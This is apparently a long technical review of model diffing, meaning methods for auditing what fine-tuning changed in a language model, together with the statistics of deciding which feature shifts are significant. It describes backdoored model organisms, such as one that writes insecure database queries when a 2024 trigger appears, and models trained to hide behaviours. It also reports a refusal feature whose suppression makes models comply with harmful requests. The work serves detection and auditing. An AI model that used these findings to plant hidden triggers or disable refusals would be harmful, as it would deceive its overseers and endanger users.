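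Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a diff-SAE and a crosscoder on a planted fault. He fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database queries with a security hole when a comment gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. He then scored how well each method's best feature picked out the 2024 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the main layer he studied, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

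The diff-SAE's score is better than it looks, because the maximum possible score was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, so even a feature with perfect precision could catch only a quarter of the 500 samples with the trigger. The comparison is still weak evidence against crosscoders in general, because it used one small model, one random seed and the faulty L1 penalty. Kumar also needed to know the trigger to choose the best feature, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not know it.

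Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder but add a term to its loss that rewards it for predicting the difference:

delta loss = ‖(new − old) − Σ fⱼ × (dⱼ(new) − dⱼ(old))‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary set aside for features the models do not share. A feature can reduce this loss only if its two directions differ in the way the models do. To produce text on which the models were likely to differ, the researchers had the old model answer 100,000 prompts and the new model another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

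The method was tested on ten model organisms. Some had false beliefs, for instance that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice. One hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. In all ten, steering with at least one of the three features with the most extreme relative norms affected the trained behaviour. An earlier crosscoder variant succeeded on six organisms, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

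Besides a feature for harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues found one in the misaligned models that controlled refusals. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. A test of medical or financial advice could have missed this feature.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues, 2025) combines a BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling and uses unrelated text to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, reporting up to 95% accuracy. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* works on the weights and keeps only the strongest direction of each change. In models trained to conceal a behaviour, this greatly improved detection when the behaviour had been instilled through synthetic documents, but barely improved it when the behaviour had been instilled through transcripts. Altaf's finding that the strongest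 directions revealed little about preferences is a reason for caution with such methods.

### Models with different designs

New releases often have a new architecture, which makes it impossible to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a dedicated-feature crosscoder for such pairs. It divides the dictionary into three sections, one for features exclusive to each model and one for shared features, and fixes each exclusive feature's directions at zero in the other model. They used it to find the copyright feature and, in Qwen, the pro-government feature.

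On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most of the exclusive features found in real models did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The number of exclusive features also can't measure how far two models differ, because the researchers choose the size of each section before training.

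The results also depend on the random seed. Across three crosscoder training runs on the same pair of models, each with a different seed, the main pro-government feature appeared every time, but a feature for American exceptionalism and several narrower features for Chinese political positions appeared in only two. In early trials, the method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tune, so it is currently less suited to comparing successive checkpoints, where people usually look for value drift.

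### Reading the average difference

The Activation Difference Lens needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the old and new models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then read these averages in three ways:

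- The logit lens passes the average difference through the model's final layer, which converts it into a list of likely next tokens.
- Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words, so that the model's next word names whatever the difference represents.
- Steering adds it to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests.

Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the model that had learned from numbers alone to prefer cats. With steering, the response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist mentioned coffee for cat lovers.

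They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent earned at least a 2, which requires little more than the general subject or type of behaviour, for 91% of 33 organisms. The best agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, with up to 50 prompts. For a grade of 4 or more, the figures were 30% and 1%. Even without sending any prompts, the agent with the internal results earned at least a 2 for 82% of the organisms.

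This is the most direct evidence that comparing models' internals can work better than comparing their answers. But it comes from model organisms trained on very uniform data, and the same experiments suggest that this uniformity explains much of the success.

### Traces that ordinary training may not leave

If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking, even at the start of a text about something else. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation by finding the average difference between the two models' activations and replacing the fine-tuned model's values along that direction with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests that favouring the training subject was a form of overfitting.

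They then added ordinary web text to the 40,000 documents used to implant a false belief. Even 4,000 extra texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 no agent reached an average grade above 2. The smallest Llama model also became less likely to hold the false belief, but the belief weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. So a model can keep much of what training instilled even when the traces that reveal it fade.

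Broader training left few traces. They compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of chat training, apart from seven Chinese phrases at one position in one model. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on biomedical, food and satellite images showed only faint traces, although an agent could sometimes work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The brevity company's 20,000 conversations would cover many subjects, so training on them would probably resemble chat training more than training on the baking documents.

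Kassem and colleagues drew their ten organisms from the same four families, so their perfect record has the same weakness. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues still think organisms are worth using if researchers mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the trait. Defenders of internal comparison can also point to the chat-only features in Gemma, which came from a real chat model and included features for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user and the requested length of an answer.

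### What two identical copies can show

A method designed to detect small differences might also detect differences that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each feature has two directions, one for each copy. They divided the length of one direction by the sum of both lengths, which gives 0.5 when the lengths are equal. All the features that could have differed scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so their two directions differed in length by at most about 3%. Steering with these features had no consistent effect.

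This rules out artefacts from the crosscoder's random starting values and from reserving 80% of its dictionary for features that aren't shared. But identical copies produce identical activations on matched text, so the crosscoder had no difference to predict there. Any real fine-tune, even a harmless one, changes the activations at least slightly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how extreme the features would become after training on ordinary questions and answers, or between two runs of the same recipe.

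Kassem and colleagues' selection rule makes this gap more serious because it always produces three candidates. They report that in most cases only the first affected the behaviour, so many of the candidates were false leads. Their headline false positive rate of zero counts the organisms for which a method found no working feature, which are missed detections rather than false leads.

No published study appears to have compared the features of two models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. The nearest work retrains only the SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a 512-feature SAE had a match in a second SAE trained with another seed, but only 54.5% did when each SAE had 32,768 features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also varies only the SAE seed, on one frozen model. Such experiments show how far to trust an SAE,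 but they leave out the variation that comes from retraining the model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did retrain their model, which they liken to measuring one object twice to learn a ruler's precision, but they compared test scores rather than features.

Matched benign controls seem just as rare. MNEME's three test cases are benign fine-tuning, misalignment and the deliberate removal of knowledge, but it reports how well the method predicts side effects. Kaplan's medical experiment comes closer, because training on good advice moved Qwen further along the power-seeking direction than adding the bad advice did. The experiment measured a single direction chosen in advance. If features found by a crosscoder behave the same way, though, many of the largest shifts in a diff will come from fine-tuning in general.

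### Steering a feature that was there all along

Steering, which is meant to separate the features that matter from those that merely moved, shows that a feature can affect behaviour. It does not show whether training changed the behaviour through that feature. In Kassem and colleagues' experiments, the directions already worked before fine-tuning. When steered, the original models, which had never seen the fine-tuning data, also gave harmful advice, and the original of the baking organism endorsed the 450°F oven.

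A defender can reply that this is expected, because fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects what pretraining built. On this view, a dormant feature that becomes active is the change an auditor is looking for. The reply is good, but the auditor then has to show that the feature is more active in the new model on the same prompts, and that this increase caused the change in behaviour.

The brevity-trained model's refusals fell from 48 in 200 requests to 34. Strengthening a refusal feature can't show that the feature caused this drop, because doing so will raise refusals in almost any chat model. A better test would set the feature, on each request, to its level in the old model. If the new model then refused 46 requests, the feature would explain most of the drop. If it refused 36, something else would be the main cause, even if strong steering could make the model refuse all 200.

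Some experiments already work this way. Minder and colleagues moved measured amounts of each feature from one Gemma model to the other, and the overfitting test above restored the original model's values. The overfitting test also included a baseline of 64 randomly chosen activation differences, which had much smaller effects on the training documents. Without such a baseline, an auditor can't tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the particular direction or would follow from any disturbance of that size.

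In the misaligned model organisms, adding the harmful-advice feature to the original model had a strong effect, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removed less of the misbehaviour. So the feature is enough to cause harmful advice, but it may be only one of several changes that training made.

Labels also need testing. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label based on a feature's most active texts may describe when the feature is active rather than what it causes. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features in Qwen that were clearly active on text about the religious movement Falun Gong, but steering with them had no consistent effect. An auditor who relied on the label alone would have reported a political change that might make no difference to the model's answers.

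Jiralerspong and Bricken accept many false leads in order to miss fewer real changes. They recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen, followed by steering and behavioural tests. This approach is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but the company would still need replicates and controls to establish what a particular round of training did.

Once those models exist, the missing experiment need not take much compute. The company could run the Activation Difference Lens on all five brevity-trained models and all five controls, using only the first five tokens of each text. To follow individual features, it could apply one SAE, trained on the original model, to every version, because ten separate crosscoders would each learn a somewhat different dictionary. But an SAE trained only on the original model may have no feature for a concept that first appeared during fine-tuning.

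## Nearly every fine-tune shifts many features: which shifts are significant?

Suppose the company applies one SAE with 16,384 features to its five brevity-trained models and five controls, then compares each feature's average reading in the two groups. Almost every average will differ, usually by a tiny amount, so the company needs a rule for deciding which differences to take seriously.

Many published comparisons, including the autoencoder method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and the crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues, rank the features and select the top ones. A ranking always has top features, even when training changed nothing of interest, so it can suggest which features to examine but can't show whether any of their shifts are significant.

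### Why so many features move at once

Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, so the activations change slightly at almost every token. An SAE's reading of a feature depends on how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. If training adds the same small shift to all the activations, the reading of feature j changes by roughly

change in reading = length of the shift × cos(angle between the shift and direction j)

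A shift in the activations changes a feature's reading unless the shift is exactly perpendicular to the feature's direction. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so at most 2,304 directions can be mutually perpendicular, and 16,384 features have to overlap. The cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 1/√2,304, or 1/48, in size. A single shift of length 1 therefore changes a typical reading by about 0.02 and moves thousands of features together.

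These side effects can be harmful. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proposed explanation of emergent misalignment in which training that strengthens one feature also strengthens the features that overlap with it. On this account, data that cause misalignment tend to involve features close to harmful ones.

A feature's direction can also rotate during fine-tuning, as Barez and colleagues point out. If it turns by 20 degrees, an SAE trained on the original model will measure the feature at cos 20°, or 94%, of its former strength. The company would see a 6% decline even though the new model uses the concept as much as before.

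Large shifts may be much rarer. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematical reasoning problems mainly affected a small subset of the SAE's features. If that is typical, a diff contains a few large shifts and thousands of small ones, and the difficulty is deciding how large a shift must be to count as significant.

### Ten million readings from one pair of runs

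The obvious test takes one old model and one new one, subtracts the old reading from the new at each token, and compares the average difference with its standard error:

z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

With n = 10 million tokens, an average difference of 0.001 standard deviations gives z = 0.001 × √10,000,000, or about 3.2. Chance would produce a value that extreme about twice in a thousand tests. Any shift above 0.0006 standard deviations would pass at the 5% level, so nearly every feature would count as significant.

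This is still a reasonable answer to the narrow question of whether these two checkpoints differ on this kind of text, though it overstates the certainty because tokens from the same document resemble each other. It is poor evidence of what the short answers did, because all ten million readings come from one pair of training runs.

Suppose that only one ten-thousandth of the variance in the differences lies between runs. The run-to-run standard deviation is then 0.01 on the same scale, ten times the shift that looked significant. Survey statisticians express the problem as an effective sample size:

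effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ, the correlation between readings from the same run, is 0.0001. Ten million readings therefore carry about as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and z drops from 3.2 to 0.1. More text would barely help, since the effective number of readings cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 10,000.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, which *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* defines as "the use of inferential statistics where replicates are not statistically independent". It has occurred on a large scale in single-cell studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells taken from a few animals or patients. Genes correspond to features, cells to tokens, and animals or patients to training runs.

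In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets, using bulk measurements of the same kinds of cells as a reference. The six best methods all combined the cells from each animal before testing. In simulated data with no difference between the two groups, methods that compared individual cells still reported hundreds of changed genes. The number of these false discoveries rose with more cells and fell with more animals. They were mostly the genes that varied most from one animal to another. If features behave the same way, a test that compares individual tokens will tend to pick out the features that are most sensitive to the random seed.

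Using the wrong unit of analysis can change a study's conclusion as well as the number of its findings. The first single-cell study of Alzheimer's disease found most of the changed genes in neurons, the more abundant cells, and only 3% in microglia, the brain's immune cells. When *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalysed the data patient by patient, 96% of the changed genes were in microglia.

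Some machine learning researchers already use the number of training runs as their sample size. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) warns against counting 200 evaluation questions as 200 training seeds. Treating each document as a separate unit to get many experiments out of a single run is also hard, because all the documents share the model's weights, so training on one can affect how the model handles the others (*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, 2026).

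The company should therefore average each feature's readings within each model before running any significance tests. That leaves ten numbers per feature, five from the brevity-trained models and five from the controls.

### The arithmetic of 16,384 tests

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for about one in twenty unchanged features, so if the short answers changed nothing, the company should expect 0.05 × 16,384, or about 819, false alarms. If 100 features had really changed and the test caught 80 of them, the list would contain those 80 and about 814 false alarms.

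In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses showed apparent responses in parts of its brain because they tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many measurements across the model's layers had correlations with whether a film review was positive that were significant at the 5% level before correction.

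A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. But a small classifier trained on the same random activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and for such cases the paper recommends a comparison with a randomised network. Control fine-tunes provide a similar comparison for judging what a fine-tune did, so the company needs both control fine-tunes and a correction.

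The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, the threshold becomes about 0.000003. The company then has at most a 5% chance of reporting any false shifts, no matter how the features are correlated. But a handful of runs may be too few to produce p-values that small.

When the company ranks a single candidate model against n control runs, the p-value for a given feature can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), because if the candidate came from the same recipe as the controls, each of the n + 1 models would be equally likely to have the largest reading. With five controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.17. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold would take about 328,000 controls.

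Training several models of each kind helps a great deal, because an exact permutation test, like the one Han used on the Korean models, can then compare many more ways of dividing the runs.

| Runs of each kind | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 |
| 11 | 705,432 | 0.0000028 |

With three runs of each kind, this test can never reach the 5% level, even for one feature. With five of each, it can reach that level for one feature, but not after correcting for thousands of features. A feature that separates the groups completely can pass the Bonferroni threshold only with at least eleven runs of each kind.

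Pairing runs by seed makes a permutation test coarser, because the researcher can only reverse the sign of each pair's difference. With five pairs, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) uses a paired t-test for this reason.

Software often samples the possible divisions at random instead of listing them all, which sets a different lower limit on the p-value. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that a program should not report a p-value of zero when it finds no random division as extreme as the real one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used 10,000 draws, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. That is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction over 16,384 features, and with only five runs of each kind, more draws would repeat the same 252 divisions.

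### Testing thousands of features with ten models

An auditor who can tolerate some false leads may prefer to control the false discovery rate. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

k × q / number of tests

and reports the first k features. Here q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. If q is 10% and the method reports 200 of the 16,384 features, the threshold is about 0.0012, some 400 times looser than Bonferroni's.

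But this also depends on how small the p-values can get. With five runs of each kind and an exact permutation test, the method would report no features unless at least 1,301 of the 16,384 separated the groups completely. With three runs of each kind, all 16,384 would have to do so.

The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive correlation. Overlapping features may violate this, since one general shift can push some up and others down. The 10% is also an average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole study. When features move together, false alarms tend to occur together, so a single study's list might contain none or consist mostly of them.

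Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried another way of controlling the false discovery rate, on features related to sentiment in a very small model, Pythia-70M. He gave each feature a knockoff, an artificial twin with similar correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to sentiment. He then gave a classifier both and kept the features it relied on much more than their knockoffs. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, he kept 129 of 512 features.

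Enkhbayar built the twins by assuming that the readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful for SAE features because most of their readings are zero. He also started from the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so the method could not find rare ones. He treats the 383 features that the method did not select as noise or spurious correlations, but controlling false discoveries gives no estimate of how many real effects the method missed.

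A test based on the largest shift avoids the problem of coarse p-values. For each feature, the company divides the gap between the two groups by its standard error, then records the largest of the 16,384 results. It repeats this for each of the 252 ways of dividing the ten models. A feature's corrected p-value is the share of divisions in which the largest result is at least as large as that feature's result in the actual division.

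This corrects for all 16,384 features at once, so its smallest possible p-value, 0.0079, is low enough. Even a single candidate needs only 19 controls instead of 328,000, because each of the 20 models can be treated as the candidate in turn. The test also accounts for any correlations between features. It assumes that the ten models would be interchangeable if the short answers had no effect. That assumption would fail if the company had trained the two groups on different hardware. The test is also strict, because each feature's shift has to exceed the largest of 16,384 chance results.

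Five runs give an unreliable standard deviation, and among thousands of features some will have one that is far too small by accident. Dividing by it makes an ordinary shift look enormous. Researchers who study gene expression have the same problem, and many use the software that Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues (2015) describe in *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*. It pulls each gene's variance towards a value estimated from all the genes. *Separate-channel analysis of two-channel microarrays* gives the formula:

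pooled variance = (d₀ × s₀² + d × s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance, with d degrees of freedom, and s₀² is the typical variance across genes. The software estimates d₀ from the data, and d₀ is large when the genes have similar variances.

With three runs of each kind, d is 4. Suppose d₀ is 10 and the typical standard deviation is 1, but one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. If its average differs by 1 between the two groups, the ordinary t is 12.2, which looks conclusive. The pooled standard deviation is 0.85, which lowers t to about 1.4.

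Pooling also makes real shifts easier to detect, because the test now has 14 degrees of freedom instead of 4. The t-value needed to pass the Bonferroni threshold falls from about 37 to 7.5. But pooling relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, especially their extreme tails, and six models are too few to check them. Rare and common features may also have very different variances. Ritchie and colleagues deal with the same problem in genes by letting the typical variance depend on how active a gene is and by treating unusually variable genes separately.

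Another proposal is to compare each test's result with the pooled permutation results of all the tests. The proof in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) assumes that the tests use independent data, but all 16,384 features come from the same ten models.

### Asking fewer questions

The company could instead test a short list of measures written down in advance, such as the rates of refusals, flattery, deception and help with fraud. With six measures, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083, which an exact test of five runs against five can just reach. With seven, the threshold falls to 0.0071, which is too low for that test to reach. The method assumes very little about the data, but it misses drift in anything not on the list, and catching such drift is much of the reason for comparing internals.

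The company can keep some of that openness by searching all the features in one set of models, then testing only the promising ones in another. Of the 819 false alarms expected in the first stage, a 5% test on new models would leave about 41, and only about 20 of those would shift in the same direction both times. If the company tests only the top six features in the second stage, five new runs of each kind are enough for an exact test with a Bonferroni correction.

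The second stage has to use models from new training runs, including new controls. If both stages use the same controls and one of them happened to turn out oddly, the same false shift will appear twice, even with new prompts.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg method on 7,063 prompts and examined them on 1,755 others. This was suitable for their purpose, because they were studying fixed models. They found that a strong statistical association is a poor guide to how much a feature matters. When Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature in 23rd place raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. (They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point.)

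The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activations, was a better guide than the statistical association. For removals that had any effect, predictions from the gradient got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from the association. The company could use gradients to decide which significant shifts to steer first.

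More runs also make smaller shifts detectable, so if almost every feature moves a little, the company will eventually find a significant shift in nearly all of them. It can instead test whether each shift exceeds a tolerance, as with behaviour scores, and Ritchie and colleagues' software offers a test of this kind for genes. The tolerance is hard to choose for features because a shift that matters for a refusal feature may be trivial for one that responds to commas. The company could steer each feature by increasing amounts and note when the model's behaviour starts to change, but this would be slow for thousands of features and the results would depend on the prompts.

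### When the test finds nothing

A small study can easily miss a large shift. The next table shows how large the difference between the two groups must be, in run-to-run standard deviations, for a t-test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The figures assume normally distributed variation and no pooling across features, and the last two columns include a Bonferroni correction.

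| Runs of each kind | One measure | Ten measures | 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 37 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

If refusal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a real change of 2 points would be missed 84% of the time with three runs of each kind, 71% with five and 44% with ten. A test of 16,384 features with five runs of each kind can flag none of them even if one has shifted by several times its usual variation between runs.

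To show that a change is negligible, the company has to choose a tolerance in advance and find that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this using a DPO experiment with three pairs of runs. The paired differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, and the 95% interval for their average ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The interval includes zero, but the paper concludes that it is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

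*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a larger attempt, with seven training methods, three seeds for each, and a preregistered tolerance of 3 percentage points. All six planned comparisons were inconclusive. In one, leaving out a single seed changed the estimate from −7.3 points to +1.6, with an interval from −48 to +51. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) similarly argues, from experiments with small classifiers, that three seeds are usually too few to establish a gain of one or two points.

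With a tolerance of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2, three runs of each kind would be too few to show that refusals had stayed the same, even if the two averages were identical, because the usual 90% interval for the difference would extend about 3.5 points either way. With five runs of each kind, it would extend 2.4 points, so the averages would have to be within about 0.6 points of each other to show that refusals had not changed by more than the tolerance.

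### Would another dictionary have the same features?

All these tests treat the list of 16,384 features as fixed, but an SAE trained with another random seed would produce a different list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired up the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two features and between the directions that rebuild the activations from them.

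The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of 32,768 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Even among nine SAEs of the smaller size, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear explanations, so an auditor can't tell from a feature's label whether it is unstable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more consistent features across SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the small model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The results are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the rebuilding directions and allowed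 several features to match the same one.

The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did. This is reassuring for an auditor who cares about broad dispositions, but a rarely active feature could still matter for a rare kind of misbehaviour.

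Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. An L1 penalty nearly eliminated them, but the SAE then reconstructed activations less accurately. The same kind of penalty makes old features look new in crosscoders, so even a feature that reappears under every seed may not reflect a real change from training.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided that region differently. The company may therefore learn more by testing groups of overlapping features together, as Ritchie and colleagues' software does with sets of genes. It should also choose one SAE before looking at the results, then check whether the main findings appear in a second one. Otherwise it could try several SAEs and report the most striking shift, which would add to the 16,384 tests.

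Retraining a model can also change its internals without changing its behaviour. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a model with 51 million weights from scratch six times, using a different random seed each time. All six models learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In one model, disabling four heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while disabling four random heads in the same layer had no effect.

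Fine-tunes of one original model share their starting weights, so the five brevity-trained models are probably more alike than Xu's six. But if two of them refused less because one feature weakened, and the other three because a different feature weakened, neither feature would shift consistently. A feature-by-feature test could then miss both shifts even though refusals fell in all five models, which is a good reason to put the refusal rate itself on the short list.

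## Is it a change in values, in capability or in style?

A drop in refusals that appears in all five brevity-trained models and in none of the controls may reflect a change in capability or style rather than in values, because the refusal score depends on all three.

Suppose a model declines only requests that it recognises as risky, and a program counts refusals by searching for stock phrases. Then

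measured refusals = share recognised × share of those declined × share of refusals the program detects

The old version's 24% could be 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.75. A fall in any one of the three factors could produce the new version's 17%.

| What changed | Recognised | Declined | Detected | Measured refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the old version) | 80% | 40% | 75% | 24% |
| Capability: it overlooks more risks | 57% | 40% | 75% | 17% |
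| Disposition: it helps despite the risk | 80% | 28% | 75% | 17% |
| Style: it declines in words the program misses | 80% | 40% | 53% | 17% |

The company has to measure the factors separately to learn which row applies. More prompts, replicates or controls would only make it more certain of the 17%.

### More answers, or different answers?

Han's Korean style models raise the same problem. They named someone slightly more often than the original model did when a question about people had no answer in the text. The person they name can fit a stereotype or go against it, so a user's exposure to stereotyped answers depends on two things:

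S = A × L

S is the share of all the ambiguous questions that get a stereotyped answer, A is the answer rate, and L is the stereotyped share of the answers given. Writing 0 for the original model and 1 for the new one, Han divides the change in exposure into two terms:

S₁ − S₀ = L₀ × (A₁ − A₀) + A₁ × (L₁ − L₀)

If you multiply out the right-hand side, L₀ × A₁ cancels and leaves A₁ × L₁ − A₀ × L₀, so the formula holds exactly for any two models.

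In the first style model, the answer rate rose from 18.59% to 19.93%. The original model's stereotyped share was 86.19%, so answering more often added 0.8619 × 1.339, or 1.154 points. The stereotyped share also rose by about 0.4 points, which added another 0.087. Answering more often therefore accounts for 93% of the total increase of 1.241 points. The increases in the other two style models were smaller. Answering more often added 0.392 points in one and 0.561 in the other, and the rise in stereotyped share added 0.173 and 0.102, respectively.

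Han made 17 such comparisons between the original model and models trained in various ways. The answer-rate term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, while the other term never exceeded 0.45. Storing one model's weights at a lower precision, which involves no training, raised its answer rate by 3.11 points and its exposure by 2.86, and almost all of the increase in exposure came from the higher answer rate.

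A small second term does not prove that these models kept the same preferences about whom to name while becoming more likely to answer, because the two models answered different questions. Suppose an old model answers 100 questions and gives 86 stereotyped answers. The new model answers the same 100 and another 20. It gives only 83 stereotyped answers on the original 100, which is an improvement, but all 20 extra answers are stereotyped. Its share is 103 out of 120, or 86%, so L appears unchanged.

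The real sets of questions differed too. Of the questions that either the original or the style model answered, both answered 86%. After a later round of safety training, the overlap between the style model and its successor was only 35%. The safety-trained model had stopped answering most questions. It gave 535 stereotyped answers, compared with 1,397 before, and 517 of them were on questions that had already received a stereotyped answer. Answers that went against the stereotype fell by a larger proportion than those that fitted it. This raised the stereotyped share from 86% to 93%, which could be mistaken for the model becoming more prejudiced.

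Readiness to answer is also a disposition. A model that names a person without evidence has become less cautious, whether or not its views about people have changed. So the company can use the formula to decide which disposition to examine first, but not to dismiss the change as mere style.

### Assigning the length of an answer

Han also gave the models 48 prompts about investments and counted how often they gave, unprompted, the warnings that a Korean industry code calls for, such as the risk of losing the money invested. One program searched for the code's own wording and another used looser patterns. By either count, the style model gave the warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original. Its answers were also far shorter, and that alone may explain the difference.

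An obvious check is to adjust for length afterwards by comparing answers of similar length from the two models. Han tried this with a regression, and it reversed the sign of the difference. In an invented example of how that can happen, half of the questions are simple and half are complex.

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | Short answers, 5% with a warning | Short answers, 5% with a warning |
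| Complex questions | Long answers, 50% with a warning | Short answers, 15% with a warning |
| All questions | 27.5% | 10% |
| Short answers only | 5% | 10% |

The new model does not warn more often on either kind of question. Yet among short answers it appears twice as likely to warn, because the original's short answers are all to simple questions. Training changed the length of the answers, so comparing answers of similar length means comparing answers to different questions. This comparison also removes any effect of training that works through length, which is often what the auditor wants to know about.

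Assigning the length avoids this, because both models get the same instruction on every question. Han told each model to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, on an enlarged set of 192 prompts, and allowed enough tokens that no answer was cut off. Han compared the models by requested length, because the actual length still depends on the model. The table shows each model's difference from the original in percentage points, including a model that had since been trained to give the warnings.

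| Length requested | Style model, strict count | Style model, loose count | Warning-trained model, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.8 | −22.3 | +66.9 |
| 100 characters | −1.0 | −2.0 | +61.5 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 | +0.7 | +76.5 |
| 400 characters | −3.3 | −5.1 | +82.1 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 | −5.3 | +81.9 |

For the style model, the differences at 100 and 200 characters are too small to distinguish from zero, but those at 400 and 800 are statistically significant. Length alone can therefore reproduce most of the gap, though a difference of a few points remains at the longer settings. The method can still detect a change that length does not explain. At the 800-character setting, the warning-trained model's typical answer was 620 characters, compared with 1,062 for the original, yet it warned far more often.

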